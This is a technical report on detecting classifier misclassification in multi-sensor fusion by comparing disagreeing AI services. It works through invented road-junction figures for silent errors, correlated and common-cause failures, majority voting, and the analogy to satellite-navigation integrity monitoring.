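# Using disagreement between AI services to detect misclassification in multi-sensor fusion

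## What it means for AI services to disagree about the same sensor data

Multi-sensor fusion combines data, features or decisions from several sensors into one account of a scene. Engineers use it in applications such as road vehicles, coastal surveillance and military reconnaissance because each kind of sensor misses something that another detects. Machine-learning classifiers now do much of the interpretation, and their wrong answers look much like their right ones because both consist of a label, usually with a score. Finding the wrong answers normally requires labelled data, meaning examples whose true class is already recorded, but a system in use has no such labels for the objects it observes.

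Suppose a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner) and a radar cover a road junction. Each has its own classifier, which sorts passing objects into five classes: car, truck, bus, cyclist and pedestrian. The junction, the 10,000 objects that cross it and all its other figures in this and later sections are invented. The camera's classifier labels an object "truck" and the LiDAR's classifier labels the same object "car". An object cannot be both, so we know that at least one classifier is wrong without knowing the object's true class.

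In this report, a *service* is a software component that reads one or more sensor feeds and returns labels, positions or scores for objects. A *feed* is the data stream from one sensor. A *source* is one feed together with the service that reads it, and it counts once in a comparison. *Disagreement* means that two or more sources give incompatible answers about the same object at the same time. An *alarm* is the monitor's report that disagreement has passed its threshold.

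Suppose the object at the junction is a car. If one service answers "truck" and the other "car", one is wrong and the monitor can raise an alarm. If they answer "truck" and "bus", both are wrong and the alarm is still correct. If both answer "truck", both are wrong but the monitor raises no alarm. This is a *silent error*, a wrong answer that all the compared sources share. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one service is wrong. Agreement may make an error less likely, by an amount that depends on how often each service errs and how often they err together, but it doesn't rule one out.

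Different labels prove that at least one service is wrong only if two conditions hold. First, the labels must refer to the same object. A mistake in *association* (deciding which detections from different sources belong together) can lead the system to compare the camera's label for a truck with the LiDAR's label for the car behind it. Second, the classes must be mutually exclusive under definitions that both services share. If the LiDAR team labeled pickups as "car" in its training data and the camera team labeled them as "truck", both services can be correct by their own definitions.

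### What the three sensors measure

A camera records how much light reaches each pixel in three colour bands. The image shows fine detail, such as markings, windows and the edge between a cab and its load. A single image does not give distance, because a large object far away and a small one close by can fill the same pixels. Darkness and low sun degrade the image.

A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Many thousands of echoes make a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions from which a service can estimate an object's size and shape. LiDAR works at night because it supplies its own light, but it records no colour, its points thin out with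 distance, and fog or heavy rain scatters the pulses.

Radar uses radio waves instead of light. Besides distance, it measures how fast an object moves toward or away from the antenna, through the Doppler shift f = 2v/λ, where v is that speed and λ the wavelength. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for road vehicles, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres, and an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by roughly 5.1 kilohertz. Radar works well in darkness and fog, but its angular resolution is poor, so it resolves shape far more coarsely than a camera. A metal body also returns a much stronger echo than a person does.

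The label "truck" rests on different evidence in each source. The camera relies mostly on appearance, the LiDAR on length and height, and the radar on echo strength and motion. The camera can fail to recognize a white truck against a bright sky when the LiDAR still recognizes it. The LiDAR might fail to recognize an empty flatbed, which is low behind its cab, when the camera still does.

In *Event Driven Sensor Fusion*, Roheda, Krim and colleagues (2019) describe earlier work that divides sensors into similar ones, which explore the same characteristics of a target (five radars, say), and dissimilar ones, such as a radar and an optical sensor. They find this division too restrictive because dissimilar sensors may still share some features. The same applies to monitoring, where camera and LiDAR both depend on a vehicle's outline, so a tarpaulin that changes the outline can mislead both.

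Their own method uses each sensor only to detect events that it can observe, such as a speed within a given range, and defines an object as a combination of events. Services can therefore contradict each other without giving conflicting labels. If the radar service reports 60 kilometres per hour and the camera service reports a pedestrian, something is wrong, even though the radar service has not named a class.

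### Where separate answers survive

A monitor needs two answers to compare, and whether it has them depends on when the system merges the sensor streams. In the standard scheme that Roheda and colleagues describe, data-level fusion merges the raw data before drawing any inference. Feature-level fusion first extracts features from each stream (edges from the image, clusters from the point cloud) and then merges them. Decision-level fusion makes a separate decision from each sensor's data and then combines the decisions with a rule.

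Only decision-level fusion produces separate answers by default. Feature-level fusion may well classify better, because the network can use combinations of features that neither sensor offers alone, but its output doesn't show whether the sensors contradicted each other. If a feature-level network at the junction returns "truck" with a score of 0.55, the score could come from clear camera evidence for a truck and clear LiDAR evidence for a car, or from two rain-blurred views that both suggest a truck. A monitor should react to the contradiction and perhaps ignore the rain, but it receives the same score in both cases.

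The remedy is to run single-sensor classifiers alongside the fused one and compare the single-sensor answers, although this takes extra computing. In decision-level systems, any rule that combines the decisions produces a single result, so the monitor has to read the individual decisions before the rule is applied.

Compensating for a broken sensor can also hide disagreement. Roheda and colleagues train their system to work around a noisy or damaged sensor by learning a hidden space, a common representation of what the sensors share, and they aim for better detection than dropping the bad sensor would give. This is sensible for detection, but it can mislead a monitor that looks for disagreement. An answer reconstructed from the surviving sensor will tend to match that sensor's own answer, so their agreement is not evidence that either is correct.

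### Which errors each arrangement can expose

Sources can differ in their models, in their feeds, or in both, and the choice decides which errors will ever show up as disagreement.

*Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion*, by Harborne, Willis and colleagues, describes two services that detect traffic congestion from the same public London traffic cameras using almost entirely different methods. One is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, that classifies a still picture as congested or not. The other, called the congestion reasoner, takes a short video clip, finds the patches that move, and uses an object detector to identify which of them are cars. It infers congestion if the ratio of the cars' speed to the speed limit is 0.4 or less.

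The network scored higher than the reasoner. Its reported precision (the share of its "congested" answers that are right) is 0.98, and its recall (the share of congested scenes that it finds) is 0.96. The reasoner's reported figures are 0.79 and 0.87, although the counts printed beside them work out to about 0.76 and 0.85. By those counts, the reasoner got 142 of 733 videos wrong and the network got 101 of 3,986 images wrong. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but when the two disagree, the reasoner is more likely to be wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and they always agree when both are wrong. With five classes, as at the junction, two wrong answers can differ.

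Because congestion is a matter of degree, some of the disagreement between two services that classify it will reflect a vague category rather than a mistake by either service. Harborne, Willis and colleagues found that most of the images their network misclassified were borderline, with a score close to 50%, and their human annotators had differed over the labels as well.

Comparing the two services does not check the camera. If somebody knocks the camera so that it points down a side street, both services may describe that street correctly, but both will be wrong about the road they are supposed to monitor. A smeared lens may make the services disagree more often, because it can cause different errors in the two models, but the alarm does not identify the lens as the cause.

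The reverse arrangement runs one model type on different feeds, such as two cameras at opposite corners of the junction, each using the same network. A smeared lens, a shifted mount or a lamp post in the line of sight affects only one camera, so the answers differ. Comparing the answers does not reveal the network's own gaps. If its training data contained no cargo bikes, it may well label a cargo bike "pedestrian" from both corners, and a third camera with the same network would probably repeat the mistake.

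Running different models on different feeds, as in the camera-and-LiDAR case from the opening, can expose both sorts of fault. The cause of a disagreement is harder to identify, however, because a dirty lens, a weak model and a faulty association all produce the same clash of labels. The sources are also not fully independent. If both teams trained on labels from the same careless annotators, both models will reflect those annotators' habits. The variety of models and feeds also makes this arrangement attractive against sabotage. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, proposes multiple inputs and data fusion as a defence against inputs that an attacker has altered to make a classifier err.

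Real systems often mix these arrangements, because many services already fuse several feeds. If the junction had three such services, one reading camera and LiDAR, one LiDAR and radar, and one camera and radar, they would not be three independent checks. If the LiDAR slipped on its mount, two of them would go wrong, and if they made the same error, they would outvote the third. With three single-feed services, the same slip would affect only one. Anyone comparing services therefore has to trace each answer back to its feeds before counting it.

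Services can also overlap in the software they use. *Provisioning Robust and Interpretable AI/ML-based Service Bundles*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, describes how the London system uses a single car detector for two purposes. The detector supplies the congestion reasoner and helps check the neural network. For the check, another tool highlights the parts of the image that weighed most in the network's decision, and the detector looks for cars there. If it finds none, the system can refer the decision to a person. If the detector starts to miss cars after dark, the reasoner may contradict the network while the check flags the network as suspect. These results would look like two separate signs that the network is wrong, but both would come from the same fault in the detector.

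### Voting hardware and independently written programs

Comparing answers to catch errors is older than electronic computing. In an 1834 essay on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, Dionysius Lardner recommended having separate human computers do the same calculation, preferably by different methods. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann showed mathematically that majority votes among unreliable components can make a reliable machine, provided each component fails rarely enough.

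Engineers turned this into triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a circuit do the same work and a voter passes on the majority result. The computer that guided the Saturn V rocket worked this way. The design tolerates a broken part in any one copy but not a mistake in the program, because all three copies run the same program and produce the same wrong number. Two cameras that share one network have the same weakness.

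In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in 1977, separate teams write programs from one specification and the system compares the results. The Space Shuttle used both identical copies and separately written software, with four computers running the same primary software and a fifth carrying backup software written by a different company. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, but when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986, the results were discouraging.

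Sensor services are only partly analogous to voting circuits. Correct copies of a circuit give identical outputs, so any mismatch signals a fault. But a correct camera service and a correct LiDAR service will still report slightly different positions and quite different scores for the same car. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as incompatible, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with voting circuits.

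### Services pooled across a coalition

Several AI services most naturally cover the same scene when several organisations do. In *Reasoning and Learning Services for Coalition Situational Understanding*, Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues define a coalition as a temporary alliance with a common goal, such as allied forces on one mission or relief agencies after a disaster. Partners contribute sensors and analytic services, and each controls what it shares. To represent a coalition, they used the London congestion system, whose cameras, maps and services could plausibly belong to different agencies.

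*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes a general layout of four layers, all spread across the partners' networks. The bottom layer contains the data sources, both sensors and human reports. The second layer turns incoming data into concepts and objects, the third fuses these into an estimate of the current situation, and the top layer predicts what comes next.

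In an invented marketplace scenario, a service that reads the public video cameras detects sudden "violent" activity, so the system retrieves recent audio from the same place and finds rhythmic chanting. Together, the two point to a harmless local dance. A monitor that compares labels would not flag a conflict, because "chanting" does not contradict "violence" on its face. Only someone who knows the dance would see the conflict, so in the version that Preece and Cerutti consider, the system refers the case to an experienced human.

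Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues describe two ways to handle services that return different answers for the same task. The system can choose an answer by rule, using each service's known accuracy, the confidence scores or a fixed preference for one service. Or it can show both outputs to a user and ask for a judgement, as the London system does when the network and the reasoner conflict. A monitor built on the same signal would also count the contradictions and set a threshold on them. A related paper, *Multimodal explanations for AI-based multisensor fusion* (Braines, Preece and Harborne, 2018), addresses AI techniques whose workings users find inscrutable. It was presented at a NATO meeting on military sensor fusion in Budapest that November.

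In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described a hypothetical in which two member states each run a national AI model on imagery and send a commander contradictory reports. He asked which report the commander should use, and on what basis. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Lynch imagined each model trained on national data with that country's own labelling conventions. The reports might therefore conflict because one model made an error or because the two countries define the same word differently, and the commander cannot tell which without documentation of how each country labels its data.

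Comparing outputs suits a coalition in one respect, because it requires only the services' answers and the place and time they refer to. A partner can take part without sharing its images or the inner workings of its model. But a partner that shares only labels may not reveal that its service uses the same feed as another service, or that both were built from the same pre-trained network.

Efficiency is a more mundane obstacle. Coalition planners use algorithms to match available sensors and services to tasks, and according to Preece and colleagues, an optimal allocation tends to disfavour bundles with "redundant" assets that do the same thing. Their original matching procedure requires each bundle to contain only what the task needs. A second congestion detector fails this condition, as would the junction's LiDAR classifier once the camera's classifier is in place. Preece and colleagues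 therefore extend the procedure so that a task can include diversity as a requirement alongside accuracy. Unless diversity is specified, the software that assigns the services will remove the source that could have contradicted the first one.

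## Deciding how many sources to compare

A planner who specifies diversity still has to decide how many sources the task needs. Each extra source can contradict an error that the others share, but it also makes its own errors, which raise more alarms. We can calculate the size of both effects with simple probability once we state how the sources err. The figures below again describe the invented junction.

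### Two sources with independent errors

Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each mislabel 5% of the 10,000 objects, and their errors are independent, so a camera error on an object doesn't change the chance of a LiDAR error on it. Suppose also that wrong answers are spread equally across the four wrong classes.

Of the 10,000 objects, both sources are right on 0.95 × 0.95, or 9,025. Exactly one is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 950, and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 25. Among those 25, the LiDAR's wrong label matches the camera's one time in four, so about 6 objects get the same wrong label twice and about 19 get two different wrong labels. The monitor therefore raises about 950 + 19 = 969 alarms and misses about 6 errors.

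The camera makes 500 errors. LiDAR gives the correct answer for 475 of them and a different wrong answer for about 19 more, so the monitor catches 98.75% of the camera's errors by detecting these disagreements. The two sources agree on 9,031 objects and are wrong on only 6 of these, so an agreed label has about a 0.07% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for a label from one source.

An alarm is much less informative about which source is wrong. The camera is wrong in 494 of the 969 alarms, or 51%, so blaming it every time would be barely better than chance. The figure is above 50% because both sources are wrong in some alarms. The wrong source is easier to identify when the error rates differ. If the camera erred on 8% of objects and the LiDAR on 2%, the camera would be wrong in about 81% of alarms, but the operator would need to know those error rates beforehand.

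The figure of 6 silent errors is also based on wrong labels being spread evenly across the classes. Suppose instead that each source puts 70% of its wrong answers on the same class, such as "bus" for a truck, and 10% on each of the other three. Two wrong labels then match with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and the silent errors rise from 6 to 13. With only two classes, as in the London congestion system, all 25 joint errors would be silent.

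### Two sources that share errors

Now suppose the errors are not independent. Each source still mislabels 5% of the 10,000 objects, or 500, but the LiDAR repeats the camera's wrong label on 40% of the camera's errors and gives the right label on the rest. Both sources therefore give the same wrong label to 200 objects, and these errors raise no alarm. The LiDAR is right on the other 300 objects that the camera mislabels, and the camera is right on the other 300 that the LiDAR mislabels. The sources disagree on these 600 objects, which raises 600 alarms.

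Neither source has become less accurate, but the monitor now catches 60% of the camera's errors instead of 98.75%, and about 2.1% of agreed labels are wrong. The alarm count has also dropped from 969 to 600, so an operator who watches only that count would probably think the system had improved. Two independent sources that each err on about 3.1% of objects would also raise about 600 alarms, but they would leave about 2 silent errors instead of 200.

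*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this kind of shortfall with "redundancy effectiveness", the gain from majority voting among several programs divided by the gain expected if their failures were independent. We can calculate a similar ratio for the monitor. With the camera alone, all 500 of its errors go undetected. An independent LiDAR would cut the undetected errors to about 6, a gain of 494, but the LiDAR that repeats errors cuts them only to 200, a gain of 300. The second source therefore achieves about 61% of the gain expected under independence.

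Sources can share errors without a common fault because some objects are hard for all of them. Suppose each source misclassifies 32% of a hard tenth of the objects (distant, half hidden, seen at dusk) and 2% of the rest, so the average error rate is still 5%. Errors are independent within each group, but across all objects the sources err together on 106 objects instead of 25. If wrong labels are spread evenly, silent errors rise from about 6 to about 27. Independence across all objects is a demanding assumption because it requires that objects the camera misclassifies be no harder than average for the LiDAR.

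The correlation ρ between the two error events is a common measure of their dependence. It is 0 when the events are independent and 1 when the sources err on exactly the same objects. If both sources err with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the approximation p² + ρp, which is close when p is small. In the example where the LiDAR repeats 40% of the camera's errors, ρ is about 0.37.

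Under the formula, a small correlation between the sources' errors matters more when the sources are more accurate. At p = 5%, a correlation of 0.01 raises the rate of joint errors by about a fifth, which hardly matters. If each source errs only once in 10,000 objects, the same correlation raises the rate about a hundredfold, from one in 100 million to one in a million.

Showing that the dependence is small can also take many labelled examples. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, if ρ is really zero, a tester needs about 4/p² examples to show with roughly 95% confidence that it is no larger than p. For the junction, that is about 1,600 labelled objects, which is manageable. For sources that err once in 10,000 objects, it is 400 million, roughly as many as a direct test of the pair's joint error rate would need. A claim that two very accurate services fail independently therefore rests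 mostly on an argument about how they were built.

### What a disagreement rate proves

So far we have calculated how often the sources disagree from assumed error rates. An operator has to do the reverse, because they can observe how often the sources disagree but not how often they err.

Let d be the share of objects on which two sources disagree, and let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates on the same objects. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so e₁ + e₂ is at least d. At least one source therefore has an error rate of d/2 or more.

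With independent errors at the junction, d is 9.69%, so one source must err on at least 4.84% of objects. The true error rate is 5%, so the bound is nearly tight. With the repeated errors, d is 6% and the bound drops to 3%, which is still valid but less useful. The bound requires no assumption about independence or about how wrong labels are distributed. For the objects already observed, it also has no sampling error, provided that association is correct and both services use the same class definitions.

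Knowing a limit on one source's error rate gives a tighter bound on the other's. If an earlier test showed that the LiDAR misclassifies at most 2% of objects, and that still holds, a disagreement rate of 9.69% means that the camera misclassifies at least 7.69%.

The totals for each label can be enough to detect misclassification. Suppose the camera service labels 700 of the 10,000 objects "bus" and the LiDAR service labels 300 of them "bus". The LiDAR service must then have given a different label to at least 400 of the camera's buses. At least one service is wrong about each of these, so one of the two must be wrong on at least 200 objects. This works without matching individual detections, as long as both services labelled the same set of objects. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) develops this kind of reasoning into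 alarms that use only the counts of each classifier's answers. He compares them to smoke alarms, which cannot identify the cause of a problem or how to fix it.

The disagreement rate gives no matching upper bound on errors. Two services that label everything "car" never disagree, but they are wrong about every truck, bus, cyclist and pedestrian. At any disagreement rate, both sources could be wrong on all 10,000 objects, because their answers for each object leave at least three of the five classes unnamed, and the true class could always be one of those. This is implausible at a real junction, but the answers alone don't rule it out. With only two classes, two sources that disagree cannot both be wrong, but one of them could still be wrong on every object.

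An upper bound needs information from outside the comparison, such as a labelled test of each source or an assumption that lets someone estimate accuracy from agreement. To see how a labelled test helps, count the errors exactly. An object on which both sources are wrong with different labels adds two errors and one disagreement. A silent error adds two errors and no disagreement. Therefore

e₁ + e₂ = d + w + 2s,

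where w is the share of objects with two different wrong labels and s is the share of silent errors. Since w cannot be negative, s is at most the average error rate minus d/2.

If labelled tests have shown that each of two sources misclassifies 5% of objects, a disagreement rate of 9.69% allows at most 16 silent errors in 10,000 objects, while a rate of 6% allows up to 200. A lower disagreement rate is worse here because errors that don't show up as disagreements must be shared by both sources. The labelled tests limit the precision of this estimate. If each source is tested separately on 1,000 objects, the average error rate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, or 50 objects in 10,000. That is precise enough to reveal 200 silent errors but far too imprecise to confirm that there are only 6.

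With two classes, w is zero and the bound becomes an equation. The share of objects that both classifiers get wrong then equals their average error rate minus half their disagreement rate. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) uses this identity to bound the error of a majority vote, because estimating the disagreement rate requires only unlabelled data.

### Adding independent sources

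With k sources and C classes, a unanimous silent error requires every source to be wrong and every source after the first to choose the same wrong label as the first. If the sources each err at rate e, independently, and spread their wrong labels evenly, the probability is

e^k / (C − 1)^(k − 1).

At the junction, this gives a probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ that two sources share a wrong label, or once in 1,600 objects. For three sources it is 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, or once in 128,000, and for five it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, or once in about 820 million.

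Adding sources also raises more alarms. All k sources are right on (1 − e)^k of the objects, and nearly all the others produce some disagreement. The share of objects with any disagreement rises from 9.7% with two sources to 14.3% with three and 22.6% with five. With five sources, about 90% of alarms come from one wrong source contradicting four correct ones. The camera still makes 500 errors, so the chance that it is wrong when an alarm sounds falls from 51% with two sources to 35% with three and 22% with five. With five sources, an operator who stopped traffic at every disagreement would stop it for more than a fifth of all objects.

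Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the effect of adding models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran up to five detection models on 2,000 images from one camera and counted missed objects, false detections and wrong classes. A single model got 80.6% of detections right. With five models, at least one was right for 95.6% of detections, but all five were right for 62.8%.

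Most of the improvement came early. The second model raised the share of cases that at least one model got right by 9.8 percentage points. The fifth raised it by 0.6 points and lowered the share that all the models got right by 3.9 points. The fifth model therefore added far more disagreement than correct answers the others had missed, although these figures depend on the order in which the models were added.

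They also tried one model with up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart across the front of the vehicle. With all five, at least one camera gave the right answer for 90.3% of detections, and all of them did for 68.7%. The different models therefore covered more errors than the different viewpoints did. The comparison is slightly biased against the cameras, because they scored every view against the objects visible from the central one.

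Even with five models, all of them erred on 4.4% of detections. Some of those joint errors may have produced disagreement, since the models can be wrong in different ways, but the rate is far higher than the one in 820 million that the junction formula gives. The simulator's detectors make more errors than the junction's services, which explains part of the gap. Shared errors probably explain much of the rest.

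The reliability model for independently written programs rests on the same assumption. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the model to Avizienis. In this model, the probability of a majority failure falls exponentially with the number of versions, provided that versions fail independently and each one rarely fails. The paper also cites later work by Hatton, who found that several versions can still bring useful gains even when their failures aren't independent. Both points also apply to sensor services.

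### Errors common to every source

Reliability engineers call several failures with one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures and explain that they matter because they can undo the effect of redundancy. For example, one flood could stop three backup pumps at once.

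The simplest way to include common causes is the *beta-factor model*, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β from causes that affect every component at once and a fraction 1 − β from independent causes.

With β = 10% at the junction, each source still makes 500 errors, and 50 of them come from a cause that gives every source the same wrong label. Perhaps every training set labelled minibuses as cars. Each source's other 450 errors fall independently on the remaining 9,950 objects, with wrong labels spread evenly. The table gives alarms and silent errors per 10,000 objects, counting any disagreement as an alarm.

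| Sources | Alarms, all errors independent | Silent errors, all errors independent | Alarms, a tenth of errors common | Silent errors, a tenth of errors common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 969 | 6.3 | 875 | 55 |
| 3 | 1,426 | 0.08 | 1,290 | 50 |
| 5 | 2,262 | 0.00001 | 2,055 | 50 |

With common errors, the third source removes about 5 silent errors and adds 415 alarms. The fourth and fifth together add 765 alarms and remove almost no silent errors. The rate of silent errors cannot fall below β × e, however many sources the operator adds. Here that minimum is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of objects, and halving β would halve it.

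The floor matters even when β is small. With two sources, the independent part of the silent error rate is roughly e²/(C − 1) and the common part is βe. The two parts are equal when β is about e/(C − 1), which is 1.25% at the junction. With three sources, they are equal when β is about 0.016%. If more than about one camera error in 80 has a cause that also affects the LiDAR in the same way, common errors account for most of the errors a two-source monitor misses.

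The second source is still worth having. With only the camera, 500 wrong labels would pass without an alarm. Adding the LiDAR reduces that to 55, even when a tenth of the errors are common to both sources. This fits Hatton's result, which suggests that redundancy can help even when errors are not independent.

The model crudely assumes that a common cause always affects every component, so a new source would make the same 50 errors. Real causes are often narrower. For example, the tarpaulin that misleads both camera and LiDAR does not affect a radar's measurement of speed. If a third source was unaffected by half of the common causes and labelled those objects correctly, 25 of the 50 silent errors would trigger alarms. Nuclear risk assessments mostly use more detailed models, called alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, with separate parameters for causes that affect two components,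 three components and so on. These models need more data, and few operators of AI services are likely to have recorded enough failures to fit them.

Adding sources reduces silent errors on hard objects but does little about errors with a common cause. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the objects are hard and each source misclassifies 32% of those, silent errors fall from about 27 in 10,000 with two sources to 2 with three and 0.01 with five. This decline is much slower than it would be if the sources' errors were independent. A team that finds many shared errors should therefore ask whether the objects were merely difficult or whether something made every source give the same wrong answer.

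### Averaging scores from correlated sources

Services often return scores as well as labels, and a system may average them before it decides anything. Suppose each of k sources scores an object for "truck", and each score has a random error with variance σ² (variance is the average squared size of the error). Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources. The variance of the average is

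σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If the errors were independent, averaging n scores would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*, meaning the number of independent sources that would smooth the errors equally well:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

n equals k when r is 0, and it equals 1 when r is 1 because every source then repeats the same error. For values of r in between, n approaches a ceiling of 1/r as k grows. With r = 0.5, two sources are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, three to 1.5, and five to 1.67, and the ceiling is 2.

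Gottschalk and colleagues measured whether pairs of simple image classifiers erred together, and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. The correlation between score errors is a slightly different quantity, but if it were that high, the ceiling would be between about 1.4 and 1.8, and a third source of the same kind would add very little.

The effective number describes how well averaging removes noise, but it can be a misleading guide to silent errors. In the example with common causes, the correlation between two sources' errors is only about 0.1, which limits the effective number to about 10. Ten independent sources would almost never agree on a wrong label, yet the junction's sources do so on 50 objects in 10,000 at any value of k.

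### A third source and the odd one out

When two sources disagree, there is no reason to prefer either answer unless their accuracy differs. A third source can break the tie. If the camera and the radar classify an object as a truck and the LiDAR classifies it as a car, a majority vote flags the LiDAR's answer as the outlier.

With three independent sources at 5% error, at least two are right on an average of 9,927.5 of the 10,000 objects, so the vote gives the correct label. On about 54 objects, no two sources agree and the vote gives no answer. The vote gives a wrong label on about 19 objects, or 0.19%. In nearly all of these, two sources chose the same wrong label and outvoted a correct one, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 × ¼, or about 0.18%.

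The vote correctly identifies the one faulty source in about 95% of the 1,426 alarms. With only two equally accurate sources, the probability that either one is at fault could be no higher than 51%. This improvement is a much stronger reason to add a third source than the further drop in silent errors, from 6 to less than 1, that independence would bring.

The argument weakens when two of the three services share errors. In the earlier example, the LiDAR repeats 40% of the camera's errors, so the two give the same wrong label on 200 objects. Adding a radar service that errs independently on 5% of objects turns nearly all of these silent errors into alarms, because the radar
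contradicts the shared label on all but 2 or 3 of them. But the camera and LiDAR outvote the radar, which is right on 190 of the 200. Overall, the vote gives a wrong label for about 2.1% of objects, eleven times the rate if errors were independent.

A third source can be very good at revealing errors even when the vote marks it as the faulty source. If the camera and LiDAR regularly outvote the radar, the operator shouldn't conclude from the votes alone that the radar is faulty.

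### The integrity check in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has used this kind of counting for decades. A GPS receiver uses its measured distances to satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are just enough to find these four unknowns and always produce a solution, so a false signal shifts the position without causing a contradiction.

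*Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*, or RAIM, compares satellite measurements with one another. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, RAIM needs at least five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite. With five, the receiver can check whether one measurement fits the position given by the other four, but a misfit could come from any of the five. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and check whether the other five agree. If they agree only when one particular satellite is left out, that satellite is probably faulty.

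Labels follow the same pattern with smaller numbers. One source is enough for an answer, two can reveal a contradiction, and three can show which source disagrees with the others. In both cases, detecting an error takes one more measurement than getting an answer, and excluding the faulty measurement takes two more.

The counts are minimums. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the same numbers and adds that detection and identification both depend on the satellites' positions relative to the user. Satellites bunched in one part of the sky are poor checks on one another, like two cameras on one pole. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM* gives the counts for a fault in a single satellite. Blanch and colleagues (2012) describe an advanced form of RAIM that accounts for the probability of faults in one or more satellites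 instead of assuming that only one can fail.

A barometric altimeter can replace one satellite in these counts. It measures height through air pressure, but the substitution works only if its reading doesn't depend on the satellites. In its manual, the FAA tells pilots to enter the current altimeter setting and warns them not to use GPS altitude, whose large vertical errors would invalidate the check. An operator of AI services could make a similar mistake by checking a camera against a radar service that takes its object sizes from that camera.

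RAIM also gives pilots two kinds of warning. One means that there are too few satellites to run the check, so the position may be fine but can't be confirmed. The other means that the check found an inconsistency. A monitor at the junction needs to make the same distinction. If rain hides a cyclist from the LiDAR and the radar, there is no other label to compare with the camera's, so the absence of an alarm should not count as agreement.

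Missing answers are another reason to install more sources than the minimum. Gottschalk and colleagues use a standard reliability formula for the chance that at least a given number of components work. The same formula gives the share of objects for which enough sources answer. Suppose each source returns a usable answer for 90% of objects, independently of the others. With two sources, the monitor can compare answers on only 81% of objects. With three, at least two answer on 97.2% of objects, but all three answer on only 72.9%, so a three-way vote would often be impossible. A fourth source raises the share with at least three answers to 94.8%, and a fifth raises it to 99.1%.

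Outages can have common causes too. Fog degrades the camera and the LiDAR at the same time, so a second camera would add little coverage on foggy mornings, when it is most needed. A second radar on a different pole would probably add more, even if its classifier were somewhat less accurate.

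## Choosing sources whose errors differ

An extra source helps the monitor only if it gives a different answer on objects that the existing sources get wrong. Overall accuracy is a weak guide to whether it will, because two services can each be right on 95% of objects and wrong on the same 5%. A second camera, for example, can be a poor check on the first camera's labels because conditions such as fog impair both.

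### Why sources err together

Shared training data can be hard to spot from outside. Two companies may start from the same *base model*, a network that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, or they may train on the same public images. Labels can also pass from one kind of sensor to another. Radar echoes are difficult to label by eye, so a team may label the camera images and copy each label to the matching LiDAR points and radar echoes. Any mistake in the camera labels then enters the training data of all three services.

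Some objects are hard for every service, whoever built it. For computer programs, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* describes this with a function called the intensity of coincident errors, which expresses how prone programmers are to mistakes that make separate programs fail together. A similar idea works at the junction. Let a(x) be the chance that the camera service mislabels object x, and b(x) the chance that the LiDAR service does. If the services err independently on any given object, the chance that both are wrong about an object picked at random is

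e₁e₂ + Cov(a, b),

where e₁ and e₂ are their average error rates. The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when objects that are hard for one service tend to be hard for the other. It is negative when they tend to be easier than average for the other.

In the earlier example, each source misclassified 32% of the same hard tenth of objects and 2% of the rest, which gave 106 joint errors in 10,000 objects instead of the 25 expected under independence. Suppose instead that the camera's hard tenth are objects that pass after dark, while the LiDAR's are objects that pass by day at the edge of its range. Each source still errs on 5% of objects overall, but both err on only 16 of the 10,000. Two sources with different weaknesses can therefore make fewer joint errors than independent ones.

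Two sensors with different weaknesses can still fail in the same place, even when both work as designed. *Use of Dempster-Shafer Conflict Metric to Detect Interpretation Inconsistency* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) describes driving a robot with sonar and a laser scanner down three hallways. Sonar has trouble with smooth walls because the sound bounces away, and a laser beam passes through clean glass. Two of the hallways had smooth walls, which made them poor for sonar but good for the laser. The third had both smooth walls and large windows, which made it poor for both sensors.

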